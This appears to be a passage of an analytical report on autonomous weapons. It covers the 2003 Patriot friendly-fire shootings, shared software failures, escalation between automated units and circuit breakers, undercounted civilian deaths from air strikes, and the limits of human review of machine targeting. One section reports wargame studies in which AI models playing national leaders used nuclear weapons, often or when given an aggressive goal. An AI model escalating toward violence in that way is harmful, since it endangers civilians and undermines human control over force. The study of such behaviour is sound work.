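The first row might describe a column of vehicles at the front, and the last row a city far behind it. A test on pictures that mostly contain military vehicles resembles the first row, so software can do well on the test and still do badly in the city. If 20 objects in 1,000 are military, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the civilian objects, a twentieth of the original rate, to keep the share of wrong targets down to 5%.

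A second look through the same camera often repeats the first error, since a fuel truck that resembles a launcher in one video frame will usually resemble one in the next. If the errors were independent, software with a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a civilian object on each look would flag it twice only 0.04% of the time. A different sensor or a person is more likely to catch the error than another frame from the same camera. A commander can also reduce the risk of hitting civilian objects by sending the drone only where nearly everything is military.

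### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The same problem of rare targets contributed to two attacks on friendly aircraft by the American Patriot system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them, for example as aircraft or particular types of missile. MIT Technology Review explained in 2005 that the crew sees the results as icons on a screen. Like Aegis, Patriot sends coded signals that prompt friendly planes to identify themselves.

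The batteries' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called their missile defence "a substantial success". They fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and the board judged that they intercepted eight and probably the ninth.

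In late March 2003, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The identification signals that should have corrected the mistake failed. According to Scharre, the battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each shot. The operator accepted the classification and approved the shot, and the missile killed both crew members. A 2021 Breaking Defense article describes Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 as happening in automated mode, but if Scharre is right, a person approved this shot.

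Commanders then kept the batteries on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot. But the battery was in automatic firing mode, so switching it to ready would make it fire. The operator either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The battery fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot.

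Accounts differ on the Hornet's part in this. Hawley (2007), who studied the shootings for the Army Research Laboratory, writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the system classified the Hornet itself as a ballistic missile. Scharre writes that the missile on the screen was not real and that the interceptor may have locked on to the Hornet because it happened to be nearby. Scharre's account may be the better one because it is later and cites correspondence with Hawley. The Defense Science Board thought there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

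A day after the Tornado shooting, a Patriot radar mistakenly locked on to an American F-16, which led the pilot to fire at the friendly radar and destroy it. Nobody died. The board reports that the pilot's side took the battery for an enemy one.

The board blamed the shootings partly on the identification equipment, which had also "performed very poorly" in training exercises. Batteries were badly connected to other air defence systems, so crews often could not check what they saw against other systems' data. The board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operating procedures, which suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq there were only nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

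Two shootings in 41,000 flights is a very low rate, about one in 20,500. But the American batteries had only 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) were against their own side. The share was this high because the batteries had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft but very few real missiles to fire at.

Hawley traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Its developers had not fully fixed the problem, and crew training, which consisted largely of routine drills, did not cover it. The crews' trust in the machine made matters worse, but the crews had mostly done what the Army taught them.

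### One flaw in every unit

Scharre uses these shootings to explain why a fully autonomous version could have been much worse. People halted the batteries after each accident and changed how they operated. If nobody could have done that, the error that killed the Tornado's crew might have recurred with other aircraft until the missiles ran out.

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it can do before someone corrects it. This grows with the weapon's firepower, speed, ammunition and range, and with the delay before correction. He compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, which gives it much more time and space in which to hit a wrong target if its software is flawed. A reusable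 drone with several missiles could hit several wrong targets, whereas a Harpy can hit only one.

Weapons that run identical software can all fail at once, a danger that a single weapon's error rate does not show. Suppose an army sends out 200 drones a day, each with an independent 1% chance of attacking a wrong target. On a typical day, they will make about two wrong attacks. Now suppose the drones work perfectly except in a certain kind of fog, which occurs on one day in 100 and makes all 200 attack wrong targets. The long-run average is still two wrong attacks a day, but they come 200 at a time. Testers who never tried the drones in that fog would conclude that they make no mistakes.

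Scharre gives a real example of a shared flaw. Eight American F-22 fighters suffered total computer failures when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed what the software would do there, even though the date line was well known.

Scharre thinks people are less likely than machines to fail together, because thousands of soldiers will rarely make the same mistake in the same way. This is true of many errors, but Hawley's findings suggest an exception. The Patriot crews shared a flaw because they had the same training and the same habit of trusting the computer. Machines are easier to correct once someone has found the error, since one software update can fix a whole fleet. Using several kinds of software would limit shared failures but make testing and maintenance more expensive.

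When drones share information, one drone's error can spread to the others. In a simulation by Ullah and colleagues, intruders got past a centrally commanded team 12 percentage points more often when one defender reported false positions. For a team that divided the work by an auction among its members, the rate changed by at most 5 points.

Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which explains why careful organisations still have disasters. It applies to systems that are both complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before people can work out what is happening. Perrow calls accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they will happen eventually, even if rarely.

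His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

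Autonomous weapons will often have both properties. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but testers cannot try every combination of errors in every wartime situation, and an enemy may be looking for the harmful ones.

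The theory is less useful for predicting when accidents will happen. It predicts that one will happen given enough time, which a year without accidents can't disprove, and it gives no rate. An army deciding whether to field a drone needs to know whether to expect an accident next week or in 500 years. Patriot is also a weaker example of the theory than it seems, because the identification failures and misclassifications were known problems that the Army could have fixed. The theory still offers sound practical advice, which is to leave enough time between a machine's actions for people to notice that something has gone wrong.

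### How opposing units could escalate a fight

When two enemies field automated weapons, each side's software has to respond to the other side's units. Neither side can properly test these interactions in advance, because each keeps its software secret. A patrol drone might mistake a harmless manoeuvre for an attack and fire. The other side's software would correctly detect the shot and fire back, and the first side would then be under real attack. Both machines could follow their instructions perfectly after the initial error. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that such exchanges could lead to "flash wars".

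Whether an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side replies. Suppose side A fires one shot by mistake, and each side's software fires back twice as many shots as it receives. B fires 2, A fires 4, B fires 8, A fires 16 and B fires 32. If each reply takes 5 seconds, the two sides have fired 63 shots after 25 seconds, probably before anyone has understood the first one. If the software fired back half as many, the exchange would die out almost immediately. Real units don't follow such simple rules, but a rule to reply with more force than the enemy used is dangerous whenever the first report of an attack may be wrong.

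One way to study this is through wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented conflict. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues described a wargame with autonomous systems in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from RAND, an American research organisation. In the game, the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show how determined they were. This is risky because a government that shows its resolve by removing people from the decision also makes it harder to back down. Wong and colleagues warn that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down.

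In a newer study, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two fictional nuclear powers in a border crisis. Earlier research by Kenneth Payne had found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In the first version of League and Dawson's simulation, the players avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again in the second, in which one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

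League and Dawson suggest that the game's goals, rather than natural aggressiveness in the models, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players had no assigned goals at first, and they could invent moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered. Their players were also language models acting as national leaders, so the results are more relevant to AI that advises governments than to the software in a drone. But people give every autonomous weapon a goal too, and an instruction to destroy all launchers in an area leaves little room for de-escalation.

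A wargame can reveal a path to escalation that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that path is. Human players know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson point out that games encourage them to act when real leaders might wait. Running an AI game thousands of times measures the model's habits precisely but doesn't show whether real commanders share them. In one set of Napoleonic games, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board, presumably because history books describe that invasion.

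Designers also build assumptions into a wargame's rules. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) had to change the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. How well the vehicles perform in such a game depends partly on the numbers its designers chose.

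### What the stock market comparison gets right

The idea of a flash war comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. According to an official report cited by Scharre, the crash began when an automated program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and fast trading programs then drove prices down further. Other researchers dispute this account, and American prosecutors later charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market.

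The comparison fits in several ways. Competing firms wrote the programs without seeing one another's code. The programs acted faster than their supervisors could, and someone who could predict their behaviour had a chance to exploit it.

The comparison with trading exaggerates how fast a war could get out of control, however, because physical weapons are slower and run out. A trading program can make another trade in a fraction of a second, but a propeller-driven drone needs a minute to cover 3 kilometres. A Phalanx gun has about 20 seconds' worth of ammunition, and an exploding drone can attack only once. A fight between drone units would therefore probably take minutes or hours, though missiles at close range could be much faster. The comparison also understates how much harm a war would do, because an explosion can't be undone, whereas share prices recovered much of their loss the same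 day and an exchange can cancel a trade.

### Circuit breakers and boundaries

Stock markets now have circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too quickly. Scharre reports that they stopped trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. They give people time to react, though they evidently haven't prevented sudden falls. Scharre objects that war has no referee who can call a "time out". Armed forces would have to build the limits into their own weapons.

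An army can shorten such an exchange without its enemy's agreement. In the example with 63 shots, suppose A's software may fire at most 5 shots before a person must approve more. A fires its mistaken shot, B answers with 2, A fires 4 and reaches its limit, and B answers with 8. The exchange ends there, after 15 shots, because B has nothing left to answer. If both sides had the limit, it would end after 10.

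Experts in a wargame run by two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, reached a similar conclusion about unmanned aircraft and ships that might meet Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, they thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused to agree or broke its promise. This was their judgment rather than a measured effect, but the calculation shows why it could be right.

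One objection is that an enemy who knows the limit will attack until A reaches it. In the example, A receives 10 shots and fires only 5. If B had meant to attack, A could suffer heavy losses by holding back. A better rule would let A's guns shoot down incoming drones and missiles without limit, and cap only attacks on B's launchers, vehicles and people. Defensive fire still carries risks, as the Hornet case shows, but it doesn't normally give the other side a new attack to respond to.

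A drone that may attack only inside a 2-kilometre square for 15 minutes can't spread a fight to the next valley, and its commander has some chance of knowing what is in the square. Such limits on area and time work less well along a contested border, where each side's permitted area may lie within range of the other's weapons. The drone also needs a reliable way to determine its position, which it can lose if satellite navigation is jammed.

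None of these limits binds a government. After 15 shots and a sunk ship, leaders may decide to retaliate and refuse to believe that the first shot was a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. He had minutes to judge the warning, and no weapon had yet been fired, whereas leaders would have real casualties to explain after an automated exchange.

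Circuit breakers also need a trigger. Shots are easy to count, and a limit on them works even when nobody knows that the targets were wrong, but a unit that makes one wrong attack a day will never reach that limit. A breaker that trips after a wrong attack can stop such a unit only if someone finds out what it hit.

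## Why failures in combat can go unnoticed

An army can usually tell when a drone has crashed or failed to launch, and the crew will at least ask for another. A failure is silent when the software confidently picks the wrong target, because everything the crew can see fits a successful attack. For example, the drone flies its route, its software labels a fuel truck as a rocket launcher with a confidence score of 0.93, and the warhead explodes.

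Failures that nobody notices make a weapon look more reliable than it is. Suppose an army launches 100 drones. Ten crash and 90 hit something, but 9 of those hit the wrong object. If nobody discovers the wrong hits, the army records a success rate of 90%, when the true rate is 81%. Its engineers study the crashes and halve them. Now 95 drones hit something and, at the same error rate, 9 or 10 of them hit the wrong object. The recorded success rate has risen to 95%, but the number of wrong attacks has probably risen too.

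Public evidence about unnoticed failures by autonomous weapons is scarce because such failures go unreported. The best-documented cases of forces not knowing what they had hit come from American-led air strikes, all of them controlled by people. Those people mistook dead civilians for dead enemies even though they had video, intelligence analysts and lawyers.

### What happens to the evidence

Suppose a drone searching for targets hits a bus. The explosion destroys the drone's recordings, and if jamming had already cut the link, no video reached the crew. The army may send a second drone to film the site, but from a few hundred metres up, a burnt-out bus can look much like a burnt-out truck.

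Damage assessment is the attempt to find out, after an attack, what was hit and with what effect. Commanders need it mainly to decide whether to attack again, so it can record a destroyed vehicle without recording who was inside. Finding that out often requires visiting the site, which the enemy often holds. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which gives the official count for 2025, lists three strikes in Yemen that killed civilians. The units involved visited none of the sites and interviewed no witnesses, because the area was contested.

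When nobody can identify the dead, the attacker may presume that they were enemies. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) describes how the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed Basim Razzo's house in Mosul on 20 September 2015. The attack destroyed his house and his brother's next door, and killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The same day, the coalition posted a video of the strike that showed the damage accurately, but it described the target as a car-bomb factory. The coalition counted the four as Islamic State dead until Khan and Gopal raised the case.

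Knowledge of a mistake can also get lost inside the organisation. Within six weeks, an internal assessment found that the strike had more likely than not killed civilians, and recommended a full investigation. The coalition still left the deaths out of its public count, which a spokesman later blamed on "an administrative oversight". When the reporters asked about the strike in November 2016, a press officer replied that the log had no entry for that date. The coalition confirmed the strike a month later, 15 months after it happened.

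The people who report on attacks also have reasons to count them as successes. The coalition had published hundreds of strike videos as evidence that its campaign was precise. It began removing them from YouTube in the weeks after the reporters' questions.

The standard of proof can leave civilian deaths uncounted even when everyone is honest. The Pentagon counts an incident only if civilian casualties were "more likely than not". If the evidence suggests a 40% chance that civilians died in each of ten attacks, the official count is zero, although the best estimate is that civilians died in four of them. At 60%, the same rule would count all ten and overstate the harm, but thin evidence tends to leave an incident below the threshold.

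### The ground survey in Iraq

To find out how often this happened, Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, soon after Islamic State had lost control of them. For a systematic sample, they chose three areas: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites there that aircraft had struck while Islamic State was in control.

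At each site they interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after. They also went door to door to map where Islamic State members had lived, and checked each allegation of civilian deaths with local administrators, security forces or health officials. Then they gave the coordinates to American analysts at the base in Qatar that ran the air war, and the analysts compared them with the coalition's strike log.

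| Strikes in the sample | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |

In the coalition's own data, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq killed civilians, or one in 157. The survey's rate of one in five is 31 times as high. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians in the survey, the reporters could find no Islamic State target nearby. In about a third, there was a target nearby, and the civilians seem to have died because they were close to it.

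The figure of 31 is uncertain because it comes from only 30 strikes, 6 of which killed civilians. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%, though even 8% would be 12 times the official rate. The sample also came from towns and a city neighbourhood, where a bomb is more likely to hit civilians than in open country. If one in five of all 14,000 strikes had killed civilians, with an average of 3.5 deaths each, as in the sample, about 9,800 civilians would have died. The coalition had acknowledged 466 deaths, and Airwars, a British group that tracks reports of civilian harm, estimated up to 3,000, though its director thought that might be far too low.

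The comparison is fairer for Qaiyara, where both counts cover roughly the same place. The reporters found that 13 of 40 air strikes there had killed 43 civilians. The coalition acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and the Iraqi Air Force, which also bombed it, acknowledged none. According to Airwars, the coalition had not responded publicly three weeks after the article appeared.

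The coalition's strike log was part of the problem. An Air Force captain told the reporters that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. But the nearest strike in the log to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, and a video the coalition had published showed a direct hit on the plant. A spokesman said a similar gap, for a strike on a bridge, arose because aircraft had hit several targets within an hour and the log listed only one. The coalition dismissed most outside allegations because the log showed no strike nearby or the report was too vague about time and place, so every missing entry made it easier to reject a true report.

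### Kabul, 29 August 2021

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the Pentagon called the mission a success for weeks despite the civilian deaths. On 17 September, after The New York Times and The Washington Post had investigated the strike, the general in charge of US forces in the region called it a "tragic mistake". An internal review had found no Islamic State members among the dead.

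The defence secretary then ordered a second review by people outside the chain of command that had planned the strike. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led it. His team interviewed 29 people and went through the data the strike team had used, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) and Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The team found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. Nobody had noticed the child at the time, CBS News reported.

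Said found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also noted that he had weeks to study data that the strike team had to digest in hours (quoted in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). He could find the child only because someone had kept the video.

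The Pentagon classified the full report and released a fact sheet. Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises his findings as too narrow. The criticism seems fair, because the survey in Iraq had already found several strikes on places with no apparent enemy target. Kabul was unusual mainly because reporters could reach the site within days. A similar strike on a village behind enemy lines, where reporters could not go, might still be counted as a success.

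### Which deaths get counted

Official counts have sometimes been more accurate than in Iraq. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) lists 46 incidents between December 2023 and May 2025 in which American strikes killed 213 civilians and injured 363. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts 208 of these deaths in President Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. The Pentagon acknowledges 153 deaths for 2025, about three quarters of that number.

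But two large strikes, on a port and a migrant detention centre, account for 148 of those 153 deaths. In February 2026 the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other Yemen incidents, all reported by non-governmental organisations. Human Rights Watch (2026) gives a total of 18 open cases, including three in Somalia. An attack that kills a driver and a passenger is easier to miss than one that kills dozens of people, and small drones mostly carry out attacks of the smaller kind.

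Even the records of acknowledged cases contain errors. For the detention centre, the table in the Pentagon's report lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the two numbers are reversed in the text.

### What autonomy would change

Autonomous weapons could leave better records than people do. For each attack, software can store the time, position, picture, label, confidence score and its own version number. A pilot's reasons for choosing a target exist only in memory unless somebody writes them down. If investigators find one wrong attack, engineers can search the stored pictures from every other attack for the same mistake. A log also doesn't depend on a crew admitting an error, though people still decide what it stores and who may read it.

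Reviewers can't tell that a unit misidentified an object from a log that contains only labels, because the entry "Rocket launcher, 0.93" looks the same whether the object was a launcher or a fuel truck. The log also has to include the picture, and someone who doubts the label has to look at it.

The greatest loss in replacing crews with autonomous units would be the crews' role as witnesses. In Iraq, the coalition learned of most of the civilian deaths it acknowledged from its own people, such as a pilot who noticed a civilian car drive into view just before impact. It rejected the vast majority of reports from outside. When a drone searches for targets without a radio link, no crew is watching, so almost the only way to learn of a mistake is through outside reports, the kind that military investigators are most likely to reject.

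Those reports will also be harder to check. The American analysts in Qatar matched allegations to strikes by comparing coordinates, but an army that launches a searching drone may know only that it exploded somewhere in a 2-kilometre square, if it exploded at all. A villager who reports a burning van in that square can't prove whose drone hit it, especially if the enemy flies similar ones.

### How long a doubled error rate can stay hidden

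When an army discovers few of its wrong engagements, it also struggles to notice when a weapon gets worse. Suppose its units carry out 500 engagements a week, of which 2%, or 10, are wrong. The army discovers one in ten of these, so it receives one report a week on average. If a software update then doubles the error rate, the units make 20 wrong engagements a week, but the average rises only to two reports.

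Two reports in a week prove nothing, because that many or more would arrive in about one week in four even at the old rate. The army has to wait until chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The number of reports typically varies by about the square root of its average, so after *n* weeks:

- At the old rate, the army expects *n* reports. If it raises the alarm only above *n* + 1.645√*n*, the chance of a false alarm is 5%.
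- At the doubled rate, it expects 2*n* reports, and the number has an 80% chance of exceeding 2*n* − 0.84√(2*n*).

The army has an 80% chance of noticing the change once these two numbers are equal:

2*n* − 0.84√(2*n*) = *n* + 1.645√*n*

This gives √*n* ≈ 2.83, so *n* is about 8 weeks. In that time the update causes 80 extra wrong engagements. If the army discovered every wrong engagement, it would need less than a week.

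| Share of wrong engagements discovered | Reports per week before the update | Weeks to notice the change | Additional wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 10% | 1 | 8 | 80 |
| 3% | 0.3 | 25 | 250 |

The last row uses roughly the ratio that Khan and Gopal found in Iraq, one in 31. Their survey counted strikes that killed civilians, including some on real enemy targets, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how many wrong engagements an army would discover.

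Eight weeks is optimistic. The calculation uses a normal approximation, which is rough for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives nine or ten weeks. The eight-week estimate also assumes that reports arrive immediately. The Pentagon took 19 days to correct its account of the Kabul strike, even with two major newspapers investigating. Adding a delay of that length to the eight weeks gives a total of about 11 weeks and 110 additional wrong engagements. If the army updates its software every week or two, it will then have to work out which update caused the errors.

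The share of errors that an army discovers can fall while the error rate rises. If fighting moves to an area with fewer phones and reporters, or the army dismisses half its investigators, discovery might fall from 10% to 5%. If wrong engagements rose from 10 to 20 a week at the same time, the army would still receive about one report a week.

### Recorders, logs and reviews

A crash-protected recorder like those on airliners could preserve the images that led to each attack by a weapon. But an airliner's recorder weighs 4 or 5 kilograms, more than many small attack drones can carry. A memory chip in a hard case would be much lighter, but somebody would have to recover it from where the drone hit. If the enemy holds that ground, it can take the recording and learn from it, just as Ukraine learned most of what it knows about Russia's V2U drone from captured ones. Protected recorders therefore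 suit weapons that stay in place or return after an attack, such as a ship's gun, an air defence battery or a reusable drone.

A drone that destroys itself would have to send its log before impact. A record of the time, position, label and score takes about 100 bytes, which even a very weak link carrying 10,000 bits a second could send in under a tenth of a second. A whole picture of 50 kilobytes would take 40 seconds, so a drone flying at 20 metres per second would have to take it at least 800 metres from the target. At that distance, an 8-metre truck is only five or six pixels long in the camera described earlier, too small for the picture to be much use. It would be better to send only the part of the picture around the target, which might be 3 kilobytes and take 2.4 seconds. The drone could then send a view from 100 metres away and finish before it hit.

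But jamming may block even this short transmission, and the signal can reveal the drone. A second drone that hangs back and films the attack, like the one at Borysivka, avoids part of the problem because it can carry its recording home, but it doubles the number of aircraft the crew needs.

Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of attacks instead of waiting for reports. In the example above, they would need to check about 400 attacks to have the same 80% chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled. At 50 a week, this would take eight weeks, which is no faster than relying on one report a week. But a random sample would also cover places where witnesses can't reach a journalist or an aid group, which reports mostly miss. The army could also concentrate the checking when it matters most, for example by reviewing 400 of the 500 attacks in the first week after an update.

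This works only if reviewers can find out what each attack hit. Khan and Gopal's reporting took 18 months, so no army will visit 400 sites in a week. Reviewers would have to work mostly from pictures, in which they can tell a bus from a launcher but often can't tell whether the people in a truck were soldiers. Visiting the sites of a few dozen of the sampled attacks would give them some idea of how often the pictures mislead.

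Old recordings can help investigators find deaths they missed years earlier. In 2025 the US command for Africa re-examined its footage of an April 2018 strike in Somalia, using new methods and information from civil society groups. It concluded that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged.

### Who investigates now

The United States began building much of what such reviews need, then dismantled most of it. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for preventing and investigating civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. A shared database for reports of civilian harm was due to open that October. Then officials proposed cutting the programme, the Army stopped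 paying for the database, and many of the staff left. By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully achieved any of the objectives.

ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the programme shrank from a little under 200 people to around two dozen. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 16 people for this work and said it needed at least nine, but it had one when the war with Iran began. The command had warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of "target misidentification".

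The programme's main research and training centre also shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). Officials told Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, that the department also keeps the centre from investigating major incidents, such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In May, The Intercept (2026) reported that the commander of the Iran war had said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The missing database could have helped to corroborate such reports.

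The Pentagon disputes part of this account. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that the department still meets its legal duties, but the inspector general found that the Joint Staff gave no new evidence for its objections. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, which would restore about a third of its former strength. Other Western countries still meet on the subject, but the United States, which helped found the group, sent no delegation to the September meeting at NATO headquarters, according to Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

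Before the cuts took full effect, the centre built a prototype AI assistant. In an exercise, it cut by 97% the time staff needed to validate information about civilians in an area. Faster validation could help planners avoid some wrong attacks, but it does not show what a past attack hit. The centre also commissioned a study of how to assess civilian harm in a large war, when there may be too many attacks to investigate one by one. The study concluded that such a war may require estimates of overall harm instead. Those estimates could show that civilian deaths were rising, but engineers would still need records of individual attacks to trace the rise to a faulty update.

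Ukraine's investigators can examine Russian attacks on the cities Ukraine holds, which is how the autonomous drone in Zaporizhzhia became known. But Ukraine's own drones mostly strike places that Russia controls, where those investigators can't go. Ukraine does review video of its attacks. Units upload film of their hits, analysts confirm them, and the units earn points that they can exchange for new drones. This gives crews a strong reason to record what they do, and the same analysts could check a sample of attacks for mistakes. But the points reward confirmed hits on Russian targets, so a crew whose drone has struck a civilian van gains nothing by uploading the film.

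## What human supervisors can catch

Only a supervisor can stop a wrong attack before it happens, because an investigation afterward can prevent only later ones. Armed forces that automate targeting usually promise that a person stays in charge. The value of that promise depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the person would catch.

### What a veto needs

To catch a mistake, a supervisor needs time to look at the target before the weapon fires, and the fastest missiles arrive too soon for that. The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the British Tornado in 2003 could have refused, but had little information besides the computer's mistaken classification.

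Time and information don't help a supervisor who misunderstands the system. In the Hornet shooting, the operator switched a battery to "ready" while it was in automatic mode, and it fired. Supervisors also need the authority to refuse and must feel free to use it. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, ends by telling officers "You can say no", which suggests that refusing isn't easy. An order to stop must also reach the weapon, which was impossible with the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

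A human supervisor can veto an attack only if they have enough time, independent information, understanding, authority and a working link to the unit. If each of these were present in 90% of attacks, independently of the others, all five would be present in only 59%.

What the machine does without a response from its supervisor also matters. An overloaded supervisor holds up all attacks, right or wrong, if each one needs approval, but lets them all through if the machine attacks unless someone objects.

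### How many errors get past a reviewer

A simple formula gives the effect of a review:

wrong attacks that pass = machine error rate × share of errors the reviewer approves

If software picks the wrong target in 10% of its recommendations, a reviewer who catches half of these errors lowers the rate to 5%, while one who catches a tenth lowers it only to 9%, which is almost the same as having no reviewer. Either reviewer would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

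Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. The table shows what several invented reviewers would do with 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong attacks approved | Correct attacks approved | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches a tenth of the errors | 90 | 900 | 9.1% |
| Catches half of the errors | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
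| Catches half of the errors, rejects a fifth of the correct recommendations | 50 | 720 | 6.5% |
| Rejects half of everything at random | 50 | 450 | 10% |

The random reviewer seems strict because it vetoes 500 attacks, but the attacks that go ahead are no more accurate than before. An army therefore can't use the number of vetoes to prove that its reviews work. It could test its reviewers by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch, much as airport security tests its screeners with false images of weapons.

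### Checking a machine against its own data

The Cipher Brief's article on autonomy focuses on what the human in the loop actually does. When software combines intercepted signals, images and records of people's movements into a list of targets, nobody has time to recheck all of that material. A reviewer can check whether the targets look roughly like the kind the army expects and catch errors that would be obvious to a person, but can't confirm that the software reasoned correctly. Under pressure, review becomes rubber-stamping, which slows the attack without making it safer.

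Checking a target can take much less work than finding it. Software might search 10,000 satellite images for a rocket launcher, while a person needs only a few minutes to look at a picture of the one place it found. This check is useful only if the picture is recent and comes from a source the software did not use. The article is therefore a little too pessimistic when it argues that a reviewer must either repeat the machine's work, which wastes the time the machine saved, or be useless.

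Suppose 60 of 100 wrong recommendations result from bad data, such as an old photograph or a phone that has changed hands, and 40 from misreading good data. A reviewer who looks only at the machine's screen sees the same bad data, so those 60 recommendations look correct. Even if this reviewer catches 30 of the other 40, 70 errors remain. If another reviewer catches the same 30 and uses a second source to catch half of the bad-data errors, 40 remain. More time would not help the first reviewer much.

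War on the Rocks (2026) describes a failure it calls the "triage trap", in which software filters out the competing possibilities and shows the commander only the target it ranks best. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. Training commanders to be sceptical does little about the triage trap, since they can't weigh alternatives they never see.

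Among other procedures, The Cove's article proposes that a second person approve any AI-recommended strike above a set level of expected civilian harm. It also proposes that a legal officer ask five questions before each strike, including whether evidence that doesn't depend on the AI shows the target is lawful. These are good questions, but in the article's scenario the commander has 90 seconds to decide and the legal officer has 30 of them, or six seconds per question. The second approver might also add little. Two independent reviewers who each catch half the errors would cut a 10% error rate to 2.5%, but if both look at the same screen, they may miss the same errors and leave the rate close to 5%.

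### Experiments on trust in machine advice

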